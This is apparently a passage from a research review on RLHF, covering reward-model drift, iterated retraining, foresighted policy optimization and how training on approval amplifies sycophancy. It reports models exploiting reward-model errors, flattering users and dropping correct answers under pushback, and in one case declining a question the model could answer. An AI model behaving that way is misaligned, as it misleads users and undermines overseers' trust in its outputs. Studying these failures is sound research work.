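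Constant updating did not guarantee stability either, as earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In the DeepMind version, the training signal for an answer is the predicted probability that it beats the competing answer, minus one half. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to this signal. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they extrapolate this from runs with at most 200,000.

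### When people or the world change

A reward model can go out of date even if the policy's answers stay the same. A coding habit that reviewers liked last year may now be a security risk, and a phrase that once sounded friendly may now sound canned. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) lists new information, changes in who gives the ratings, and cultural trends among the reasons preferences shift. The AI system itself may also change what people like.

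The team adds time to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′ at time t) = sigmoid(r(y, t) − r(y′, t)).

The standard model treats a change of mind as noise, so if most of the data comes from before the change, the reward model learns the old preference. Son and colleagues instead multiply each comparison's loss by γ^age, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from 14 time steps ago counts about half as much as a new one, and one from 50 steps ago counts about 8% as much.

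Forgetting old comparisons limits how much data the reward model can learn from. With equal amounts of data in each step, γ = 0.95 leaves it with at most the equivalent of 20 steps' worth of comparisons, however long the record is. In theory, γ should therefore be smaller when preferences change more. The theory also gives an upper bound on the reward lost through imperfect learning. If the total drift stays fixed, this bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Comparable bounds for constant preferences shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as much.

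Son and colleagues applied the weighting to direct training on comparisons, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In one test, they gradually shifted survey answers from those typical of the United States to those typical of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard training. Adding the date to the prompt made little difference. In other tests, they switched abruptly from one labeling model to another, and the weighted method led by as much as 20 percentage points when most preferences reversed shortly before the end. When 70% or fewer of the preferences changed, they report that the two methods performed about equally well.

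The researchers simulated all of this drift, and most preferences are likely to reverse in only a few everyday tasks. Real cases, such as the sudden loss of accuracy in Meta's September 2024 preference model, are also harder to interpret. A developer could tell a change in tastes from a change in the policy by asking a similar group of people to judge a fixed set of old answers again. If their choices match the old labels but the reward model does badly on recent answers, the policy has changed. If their choices have changed, the old labels are out of date.

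### The era of experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader case against fixed human judgments. Raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. This is their main complaint, rather than that the judgments go out of date. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

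Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from long streams of experience, with rewards grounded in what actually happens. A health assistant's reward, for example, might draw on resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A person's report also counts as grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than a judgment of the recipe. A user would set a broad goal, a neural network would turn the relevant measurements into a reward, and the user's feedback would keep adjusting that network. Silver and Sutton see a safety benefit in this because people could correct a harmful reward step by step, though they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

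The essay proposes a research program and leaves open how well such correction would work. A grounded signal can still be a poor measure of what people want. The hearts users gave Meta's chatbot were a real consequence of its replies, but training on them taught it to say goodbye too soon. Step-by-step correction also depends on someone noticing the harm before it becomes serious.

### What if the policy is frozen too?

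The case for updating the reward model is much weaker if the developer also freezes the policy. Without further training, the policy can't keep moving toward answers that the reward model overrates. Any overoptimization from before release will remain, however.

Best-of-n sampling is a partial exception, since the reward model still chooses which answers users see. But if the policy and n are both fixed, the amount of optimization is also fixed. For example, choosing among 16 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of about 1.8 both on the first day and a year later. The risk grows if the developer raises n, or if an agent's external memory leads it to produce new kinds of answers.

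The remaining cause is change in people and the world, including new kinds of questions from users. To keep up, developers would have to retrain the reward model and then either retrain the policy too or at least use the new reward model to select answers. How often they would need to do this depends on how quickly preferences change in a particular task, which cannot be measured by simulating drift.

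## Does retraining on a system's own output correct errors or entrench them?

Retraining can do either. Errors mostly shrink in experiments where the labels are accurate, the developer keeps the old comparisons, and every round restarts the policy from its original version. Errors can persist or grow when each round continues from the last round's policy, or when the policy never produces the responses that would reveal a mistake.

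Retraining is a loop in which people label the policy's responses, and those labels determine what the policy trains toward next. Responses the policy never generates don't get labeled, which limits what the next reward model can learn.

### Two predictions

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers. Training makes the policy long-winded, labelers see many padded answers and reject them, and the next reward model gives padding a lower score. *The Flip Side of RLHF* formalizes this optimistic prediction. Training pushes the policy toward responses the reward model gets wrong, and retraining reduces the reward model's errors on those responses. The argument holds only if pursuing higher scores leads the policy toward the reward model's errors, those errors show up in the reward model's training loss, and the KL penalty is weak enough for the policy to reach them.

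Developers have used retraining for this purpose for years. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the method to a 2022 project at the AI company Anthropic, whose reward models had been trained on too few high-scoring answers to rate them accurately.

The pessimistic prediction comes from Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They split a response's score into its true utility, U, and the reward model's error:

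r = U + error.

Policy training raises both parts because it can't separate them. Labelers can then correct the error, but the policy may already have shifted to exploiting another. For example, by the time padding stops raising the reward, the policy may have learned a confident tone that the reward model also overrates.

Gauthier and colleagues also make the stronger claim that retraining reinforces the errors the policy exploits. It is less clear why this would happen when the labels are accurate, since a correct label on an overrated answer should lower its score. Their simplest model shows how an error can at least survive any number of correct labels.

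### How an error survives correct labels

In this model, a response is a list of numbers, y, which could stand for the amounts of detail and jargon in an answer. The reward model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The policy maximizes that score minus a cost of (β/2)‖y‖², which stands in for the KL penalty, so its best response is y = w/β, where w is the list of weights. After each round, the reward model compares its score with the true utility and updates its weights:

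new w = (1 − decay) × w + η × (U − score) × y.

Here η is the learning rate, and decay is a small shrinkage that many training methods apply. Because y is a multiple of w, the update can make all the weights larger or smaller, but it can't change their proportions.

Suppose readers want detail and dislike jargon, but the first reward model rewards both equally. The policy then puts equal amounts of detail and jargon into every answer. The labels accurately measure how satisfied readers are overall, but the reward model can't learn from them that readers want only the detail, because the two always appear together in equal amounts.

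Gauthier and colleagues prove that, if the learning rate is small enough and some other conditions hold, the process settles on a suboptimal response. The update formula also implies that, without decay, the score for this response equals its true utility. A developer who tested the reward model on the policy's current responses would find no error, and further retraining would change nothing.

Wolf and colleagues discuss such resting points using the theory of performative prediction, which studies models whose use changes their future data. A reward model is "performatively stable" if optimizing a policy against it and then retraining produces the same reward model, and they describe a stable model as no longer overoptimized. In the linear example, however, the reward model is stable but the policy still doesn't write what people want. Wolf and colleagues also point out that iterated RLHF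 may never reach a stable point, because a small change in the reward model can lead to a large change in the policy.

### The policy as leader, the reward model as follower

Gauthier and colleagues analyze the loop as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader because its responses become the training data, and the reward model is the follower because developers fit it to those data. The mathematics applies whether or not either one plans ahead.

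Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, and φ*(θ) is the reward model that results from training on the policy's responses. After retraining, the policy faces the objective J(θ, φ*(θ)). The gradient of this objective, the direction in which it rises fastest, has two parts:

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first part of the gradient describes how the policy's score would change if the reward model stayed fixed. The second, parameter-steering part describes how a change in the policy would alter the labeled data, then the next reward model, and finally the scores. Standard methods use only the first part, so they train the policy as if the reward model were frozen, even when it will soon be replaced. Gauthier and colleagues attribute a failure they call "alignment collapse" to this omission. In this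 failure, the policy keeps exploiting the reward model's blind spots, and the loop doesn't settle where it would if the policy followed the full gradient.

Calculating the steering part requires knowing how much a single response moves the reward model. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, measure the direction and distance that a model's fitted parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more. An example has a large influence if the current model fits it poorly and the rest of the data only weakly constrains the parameters.

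With influence functions, the full gradient becomes an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward. Each response earns its current score plus a bonus or penalty for its effect on the next reward model. It earns a bonus when labeling it would raise the scores of the policy's output as a whole. In principle, a response could therefore earn a bonus by making the next reward model score other responses too highly. Accounting for steering doesn't guarantee better alignment, and Gauthier and colleagues say only that it can help where standard training suffers from collapse.

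### Foresighted policy optimization

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's reward. The exact term requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, which is impractical for a large model. The simplified version considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. If the reward model minimizes squared error, the correction is

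−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²,

where ‖∇r‖² is the squared length of the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's parameters. It measures how easily training on the response would move its score. An overrated response has r above U and loses points, an underrated one gains points, and an accurately scored one keeps its score.

Suppose one answer has a score of 8 but a true utility of 5, while another has a score of 7.5 and a true utility of 7.5. Standard training favors the first. If the squared gradient length is 2 and the correction has a weight of 0.1, the first answer's score drops to 8 − 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 7.4, and training now favors the second.

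Developers don't know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" version. A training step changes a response's score by roughly the learning rate times the correction, so developers can estimate the correction from the difference between the scores given by the last two versions of the reward model. A response whose score has just fallen was probably overrated. With pairwise comparisons, both versions of the method replace r − U with the reward model's overconfidence, which is its predicted probability that people prefer a response minus the true probability.

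### What the experiments found

In the main simulation, each response was a point in ten dimensions. True utility peaked at 10 at a single point and fell steeply around it. The reward model, a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent responses, five of which were new each round. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy first moved toward the best point and then drifted away. The policy with the correction, which was calculated from true utility, ended close to that point.

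Two simpler changes also worked. When Gauthier and colleagues enlarged both layers to 256 units, standard training largely avoided the collapse. Keeping every past response also let the standard policy approach the best point, although increasing the memory from 1 to 500 responses didn't consistently help. So in this simulation, collapse mainly affected a small reward model that retained little of its data, as Ackermann and colleagues' argument would suggest.

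The language model experiment ran for 500 rounds. In each round, a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, and the reward model's score (with or without a correction) determined which answer the policy trained on. Only the reward model's last layer was trainable. An AI judge then compared how the final models answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

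| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true preferences vs. standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs. standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The second result is more relevant in practice because no developer has access to true preferences, but the evidence for it is weak. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and Gauthier and colleagues trained each model only once.

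The problem with the first result is that "true utility" was the probability that a frozen Llama model gave to each answer, and the policy had started as a copy of that model. The correction therefore favored answers that the original model found likely, much as an ordinary KL penalty would. The team compared the three trained models only with one another, so the experiment doesn't show whether foresight or closeness to the original model produced the gain, or that the standard model had become worse than the original. Some of the wins may also reflect caution. In the paper's sample answers, the corrected model declined to answer whether common vaccines permanently modify DNA, a question the standard model answered correctly.

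The theory also assumes strong convexity, which means the reward model's loss curves upward in every direction and has a single lowest point. The team checked this assumption at 81 moments in the ten-dimensional simulation, and it failed every time. The failure is a bigger problem for the proofs than for the method, because the simplified correction still changed the policy in nearly the same direction as a version that used the second derivatives, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 is a perfect match).

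### Evidence that retraining helps

Wolf and colleagues ran four full rounds of RLHF and found less overoptimization with each round. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Most results come from eight separate runs.

After one round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted each time kept positive gold scores even beyond that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained with every method the team tried.

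Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but by round four the pool was four times the size of the newest batch. When Wolf and colleagues drew a sample the size of one batch from all four rounds, it did only slightly better than the newest batch alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having more data rather than from including earlier rounds in particular. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no substitute for pooling when the models were smaller, though combining the scores of several larger ones came close.

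The policy's starting point mattered just as much. Restarting every round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four, even though the reward model was getting new labels. By then the policy's responses had become less varied, which left training with fewer alternatives to reinforce. A better reward model evidently doesn't repair a policy that earlier training has damaged. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

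Restarting discards whatever useful behavior the policy learned in the previous round. Wolf and colleagues suggest that continuing from a blend of policies could catch up with restarting over more rounds, especially with larger reward models, but they did not run enough rounds to find out.

### Why restarting matters

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) test restarting more directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave small language models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained them on comparisons without a separate reward model. In every comparison, the newest model's response was preferred to the original model's. This mimics users who steadily prefer whatever the latest version does.

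The traits grew under a wide range of settings when each round continued from the previous one, sometimes to extremes. When each round restarted from the original model, they grew in only one configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second round.

The continuing runs also replaced the reference model with the latest checkpoint each round, so nothing penalized the total distance from the original model. An AI judge still rated most of these models fairly coherent, although sentences became much shorter in some runs. A developer who monitored only general quality could miss the change.

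Imitating earlier output alone rarely made a trait grow. In one series of tests, Roe and colleagues trained fresh copies of a model on documents written by its predecessor, and a trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. The steady preference for one side seems to drive the growth. The researchers built that preference into the experiment, so the results show what such a preference would do but don't establish whether real users have one.

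### How the studies differ

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different loops.

| Study | Source of labels | Old data | Start of each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | True utility | Last 50 responses | Previous policy | Policy drifts away from the best response |
| Same simulation, full history | True utility | All | Previous policy | Policy approaches the best response |
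| Wolf and colleagues | Fixed gold model | All | Original policy | Less overoptimization each round |
| Wolf and colleagues | Fixed gold model | Sample from all rounds | Previous policy | No recovery after round two |
| Roe and colleagues | Newest model always wins | Newest only | Previous policy | Traits often grow |
| Roe and colleagues | Newest model always wins | Newest only | Original policy | Traits mostly stay level or fade |

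In the ten-dimensional simulation, keeping all the data was enough for the policy to continue training safely. No one has shown the same for language models, whose responses can also become less varied with continued training.

Label quality also matters. In the first four rows, every new response got a label that was correct by definition. At the other extreme, a developer can let the reward model label new responses with its own scores. Huang and colleagues tested this by retraining only the final scoring layer, and they blame the self-generated labels for the method's quite limited gains over a frozen reward model.

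In the Google DeepMind experiment, the periodic schedule both pooled its data and restarted from the original policy, while the continual schedule never restarted. A loop with only a few hours between versions leaves little time to restart and repeat all the earlier training.

### A bias that comes with quality

Pooling and restarting can still take several rounds to work when the same answers have both a flaw and a virtue. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a case by training a 7-billion-parameter policy to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the winning answer contained "AI" in 41% of the resulting comparisons, while only the losing answer did in 0.12%. A survey of human raters found a similar imbalance.

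The labels were reasonable because the winning answers were better. But a comparison doesn't record the reason for a choice, so the reward model learned to favor the word "AI" along with the quality. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%.

Hahm and colleagues next ran five rounds with pooled data, restarting from the initial policy each time. The word spread just as quickly in rounds two and three as in the first. It spread more slowly in round four, and the fifth round largely suppressed it, but answer quality also improved more slowly in that round. Suppression took this long because the best policy from each early round used the word almost every time, so most new comparisons were between two answers that both contained it. These comparisons gave the reward model no information about the word and only diluted the earlier, misleading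 ones.

The reward model had the same difficulty as the one that never saw detail without jargon. Pairs of otherwise similar answers offered more direct evidence, and GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without "AI" in 79% of them. Adding such pairs to the training data might fix the problem sooner than waiting for the policy to produce them, but the researchers used them only to check the judge for bias. They also leave open whether links this strong between quality and bias arise in ordinary training.

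### If the labels report approval

FPO assumes that labels measure true utility. In a live product, they may instead measure whether users approved of an answer, and people sometimes approve of agreement more than of a needed correction. The formula then becomes −(r − A) × ‖∇r‖², where A is approval.

Suppose a user has made a mistake. One answer points it out, the other praises the user's reasoning, and the reward model gives both a score of 7. With the same weight and gradient length as before, the results are:

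| Answer | True utility | Approval | Score corrected with true utility | Score corrected with approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 8 | 6 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Praises the reasoning | 5 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

The correction favors the honest answer if it uses true utility, but if it uses approval, it favors the praise and so preserves the bias in the labels. The lookahead version has the same weakness, because praise that gains points after retraining appears to have been underrated.

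Pooling labels doesn't help if every batch is biased in the same direction, since more data only gives a more precise estimate of what users approve of. Restarting limits how far a bias can build up from one version to the next, but each new policy still trains toward it. Roe and colleagues therefore advise developers who keep training on feedback to track traits that raters like but the developer doesn't want, such as exaggerated positivity. That requires a measure of quality separate from the feedback, like the one Suhr and Artzi had in their card game.

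## Why does training on approval make a model agree too much?

Training on approval makes a model agree with users more when answers that agree tend to score higher than answers that correct them. Suppose someone asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and adds that they think it does. If raters prefer the answer that confirms this mistake, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and reinforcement learning then makes them more common. Even a slight preference among raters can produce a lot of this behavior, which is called sycophancy.

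In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when training on such a preference makes a model more sycophantic than it was before.

### How optimization amplifies agreement

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A equal 1 for an answer that agrees with the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. The ideal policy reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r / λ) / Z. Average A under this policy, subtract its average under the reference model, and the result is

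change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(r / λ)) / Z.

Agreement rises exactly when Cov, the covariance across the reference model's own answers, is positive. This happens when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r / λ), meaning that they make up a larger share of the high-scoring answers than of all answers. The theorem holds for any measurable trait, so it also applies to the goodbyes that Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions.

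Because A has only two values, the formula has a simpler form. Let p be the share of the reference model's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r / λ) among agreeing and correcting answers. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training increases agreement only slightly if the model almost never agreed with a false belief to begin with. If m₁/m₀ is 2.7, one round of training raises agreement from 30% to 54%, but from 1% to only 2.7%.

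When the KL penalty is strong, training favors whichever group of answers, agreeing or correcting, has the higher average score, but when it is weak, a few very high scores can determine the direction instead. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, training increases agreement. At λ = 0.5, agreement falls because of the few high-scoring corrections. A few very high-scoring flattering answers could have the opposite effect.

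Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. The change in average agreement is N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where A is an answer's agreement and U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than it does. As N grows, the change depends more on how common agreement is among the highest-scoring answers.

### How raters' choices become a score gap

A reward model can learn how much to reward agreement only from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs equals the average amount by which the reward model scores the agreeing answer above the correction. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model has unlimited data and capacity. For example,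 if raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every mixed pair, the agreeing answer will score about 0.5 higher.

Raters can prefer agreement most of the time even when the average reward gap is negative. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the average gap is about −0.1 because the few very bad answers lower it so much.

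Raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. The conjecture matters for live feedback because the person who clicks the thumbs-up button also wrote the prompt, whereas a hired annotator usually has no stake in the user's belief.

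To see how common the gap is, the team used a set of factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They scored the answers with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Tone may explain part of this, since instructing the language model to support the user could also have made its answers more encouraging.

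The gap predicted how optimization would affect sycophancy. The researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a different model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. So the same reward model can make a policy more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a stricter test, using only questions where the reward model ranked the correct answer first when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, every reward model preferred that answer in more than 24% of cases, and the worst did so in 63%.

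### A moving reference compounds the bias

In a hypothetical example, a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 above every correction, and λ = 0.5. Each round of training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5 / 0.5), or about 2.7, so the first round raises agreement from 30% to 54%.

The next rounds depend on which policy serves as the reference model:

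| Round | Reference: latest policy | Reference: original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 76% | 54% |
| 3 | 90% | 54% |

The reward model is frozen in both columns, and the raters' preference never gets stronger. With a moving reference, each round applies the same factor to odds that earlier rounds have already raised. After k rounds, the policy is the same as a single round would produce with a KL penalty of λ/k. Three rounds at λ = 0.5 are thus equivalent to one round at about 0.17, even though the developer never changed the setting. With a fixed reference, the optimal policy is the same in every round, so agreement stays at 54%.

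Freezing the reward model therefore doesn't prevent sycophancy from growing if the reference keeps moving. This may partly explain why traits grew in the continuing runs by Roe and colleagues. The same concern applies to the Google DeepMind experiment, where the anchor also moved.

However, keeping the reference fixed also slows improvement in real quality. A moving reference compounds everything the reward model favors, good and bad, which may be why it raised the win rate so much in the OCRM tests.

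### What updating the reward model can add

In the example, the score gap stays at 0.5. If the developer also retrains the reward model on live feedback, the gap can grow, and the data can become less useful for correcting it.

- **Users who like flattery stay and vote.** Suppose half of the users choose the agreeing answer 75% of the time and the other half have no preference. Together they choose it 62.5% of the time, which gives a gap of about 0.5. If users without the preference drift away until they make up only a fifth of the total, the figure rises to 70% and the gap to 0.85. No one has changed their mind. With λ = 0.5 and the original policy as the reference, agreement now settles at 70% instead of 54%.
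- **Fresh data contain fewer corrections.** If the policy writes both answers in a comparison, the chance of a mixed pair is 2p(1 − p). That is 42% when the policy agrees 30% of the time, but less than 20% when it agrees 90% of the time.

The second effect makes the gap harder to measure without widening or narrowing it. This is mainly a problem for a developer who wants to reverse the gap. Keeping old comparisons preserves mixed pairs, along with any bias in them.

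Updating the reward model can also reduce excessive agreement if the new labels come from people who check the facts. If corrections score 0.5 higher than agreement, the same calculation shows the policy's rate of agreement falling from 90% back to 30% after three rounds with a moving reference. The case for updating therefore depends on who provides the new labels.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

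Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that leaves the rest of the reward alone. On prompts with a false belief, the developer trains on r − c·A instead of r, where

c = max(0, λ log(m₁ / m₀)).

If agreement has no advantage, c is zero and nothing changes. In the example, c is 0.5, which cancels the gap and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model. A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so they also derive a version with a single value of c for all false-belief prompts.

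The penalty prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove what the reference model already has. If a developer adds the penalty after one uncorrected round and uses the latest policy as the reference, agreement will stay at 54%. Small errors can also add up when the reference is updated each round. Suppose the penalty cancels only 90% of the gap, leaving 0.05. Agreement rises to about 32% and stays there if the reference is fixed, but reaches 54% within ten rounds if the reference is updated.

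The harder problem is that the penalty requires a detector that can recognize both a false belief and an answer that endorses it. Users often imply their views instead of stating them, and an answer can endorse a view by leaving out an objection. A policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

The team did not test the penalty in training. They cite earlier work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. *One Bias After Another* describes a less successful attempt to remove the preference for agreement with a linear change to the reward model's internal representations. The change could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

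### How much do people favor agreement?

The theory holds only if people favor agreement even when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study, checked this in three public datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd workers chose the more helpful of two responses. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted through an open website. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared responses that researchers had collected to study differences in values.

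An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response validated it. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more validating response minus the percentage in which they chose the less validating one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
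| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the broad claim that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally like agreement. But a reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with invalid claims.

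For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favored validation, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored the response that validated less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting shapes the role people adopt, with Arena voters picking what they personally like and the annotators thinking more about values. Live feedback in a product is more like Arena voting. Arena voters' preference for validation was also stronger when the stakes were higher, rising from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones.

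These figures describe correlations in existing data. In Chatbot Arena the two responses usually come from different models, so the more validating one may also be better in other ways. The researchers didn't train any models on the datasets, so the study doesn't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that offer more direct evidence that validation itself raises ratings. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be their fault, then read an AI response that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

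In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model 6–9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the live conversations, the sycophantic chatbot made participants feel 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants called the sycophantic model objective and fair about as often as the other one, so they may not have recognized the flattery, in which case they couldn't penalize it in their ratings.

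The live experiment probably doesn't measure how people would choose between flattery and balanced advice. The non-flattering chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have rated it lower for harshness rather than honesty. Each person also saw only one chatbot, so the ratings can't be converted directly into the probabilities that a reward model learns from.

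Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with a third experiment and 2,405 participants in total. They warn of a feedback loop in which engagement figures and training both reward sycophancy. Their finding on repeat use supports part of that loop, but it is based on people's stated intentions. It also doesn't show that people who dislike flattery leave, which would have to happen for the remaining voters to become more biased.

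### Sycophancy without biased raters

The problem also has sources other than biased human choices. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model whose training data are public. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, objected to the answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. Training directly on comparisons raised this rate from 12% to 32%.

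The comparisons didn't favor agreement with mistakes. When exactly one of two responses endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. The problem came from which models wrote the responses. In about half of the data, a large model wrote every chosen response and a very small one wrote every rejected response. The large model was better, but it also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. The trained model seems to have learned the overall difference between the two, including a habit that wasn't visible in the comparisons. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels in this part of the data, the rate fell to 0.6%.

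Filtering out suspicious examples didn't help, and a random sample of less than a third of the data was enough to produce the full effect. This is consistent with the covariance theorem, which depends on what the reward favors, not how it came to favor it. Developers therefore can't rule out a future increase in sycophancy by inspecting the labels. The risk should be smaller if the same policy writes both responses, but it could return in a loop that compares a new version of the policy with an old one, because the label then rewards every difference between the two versions, including unwanted ones.

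AI judges can also introduce a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic responses. They had an AI model write a scoring rubric for each value. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each rubric and with an opposite version that played the value down.

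After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to follow these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite rubrics. The gap grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250, 1.7 at step 500 and 3 at step 1,000, although the rubrics never changed. The effect is modest, and the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

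In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked models the same questions with and without a user's incorrect belief, which separates errors caused by the belief from ordinary mistakes. As the title indicates, a developer who wants only a friendlier tone may also get more agreement.

Some sycophancy is there before any of this training begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models, from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. They found two behaviors with different origins:

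- **Deferring to a claim in the prompt.** Every base model already shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and it gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. Later training changed the strength of this effect but mostly kept the ranking of sources.
- **Giving in to an objection.** When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, including answers it had held firmly.

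The second behavior appeared when models learned from example answers, before preference training. Preference training made it worse in the OLMo 2 models but reduced it in the Tülu 3 models. Training on approval is therefore one cause among several, and its effect depends on the data and methods. The tests used multiple-choice questions, mostly on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently.

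These results help explain where the theory's p comes from. Pretraining and example answers give the policy some tendency to agree with mistaken users, which reward training can then raise or lower. If a developer lowers that tendency before reward training, a biased score has less to amplify.

### Personalization can increase agreement without training

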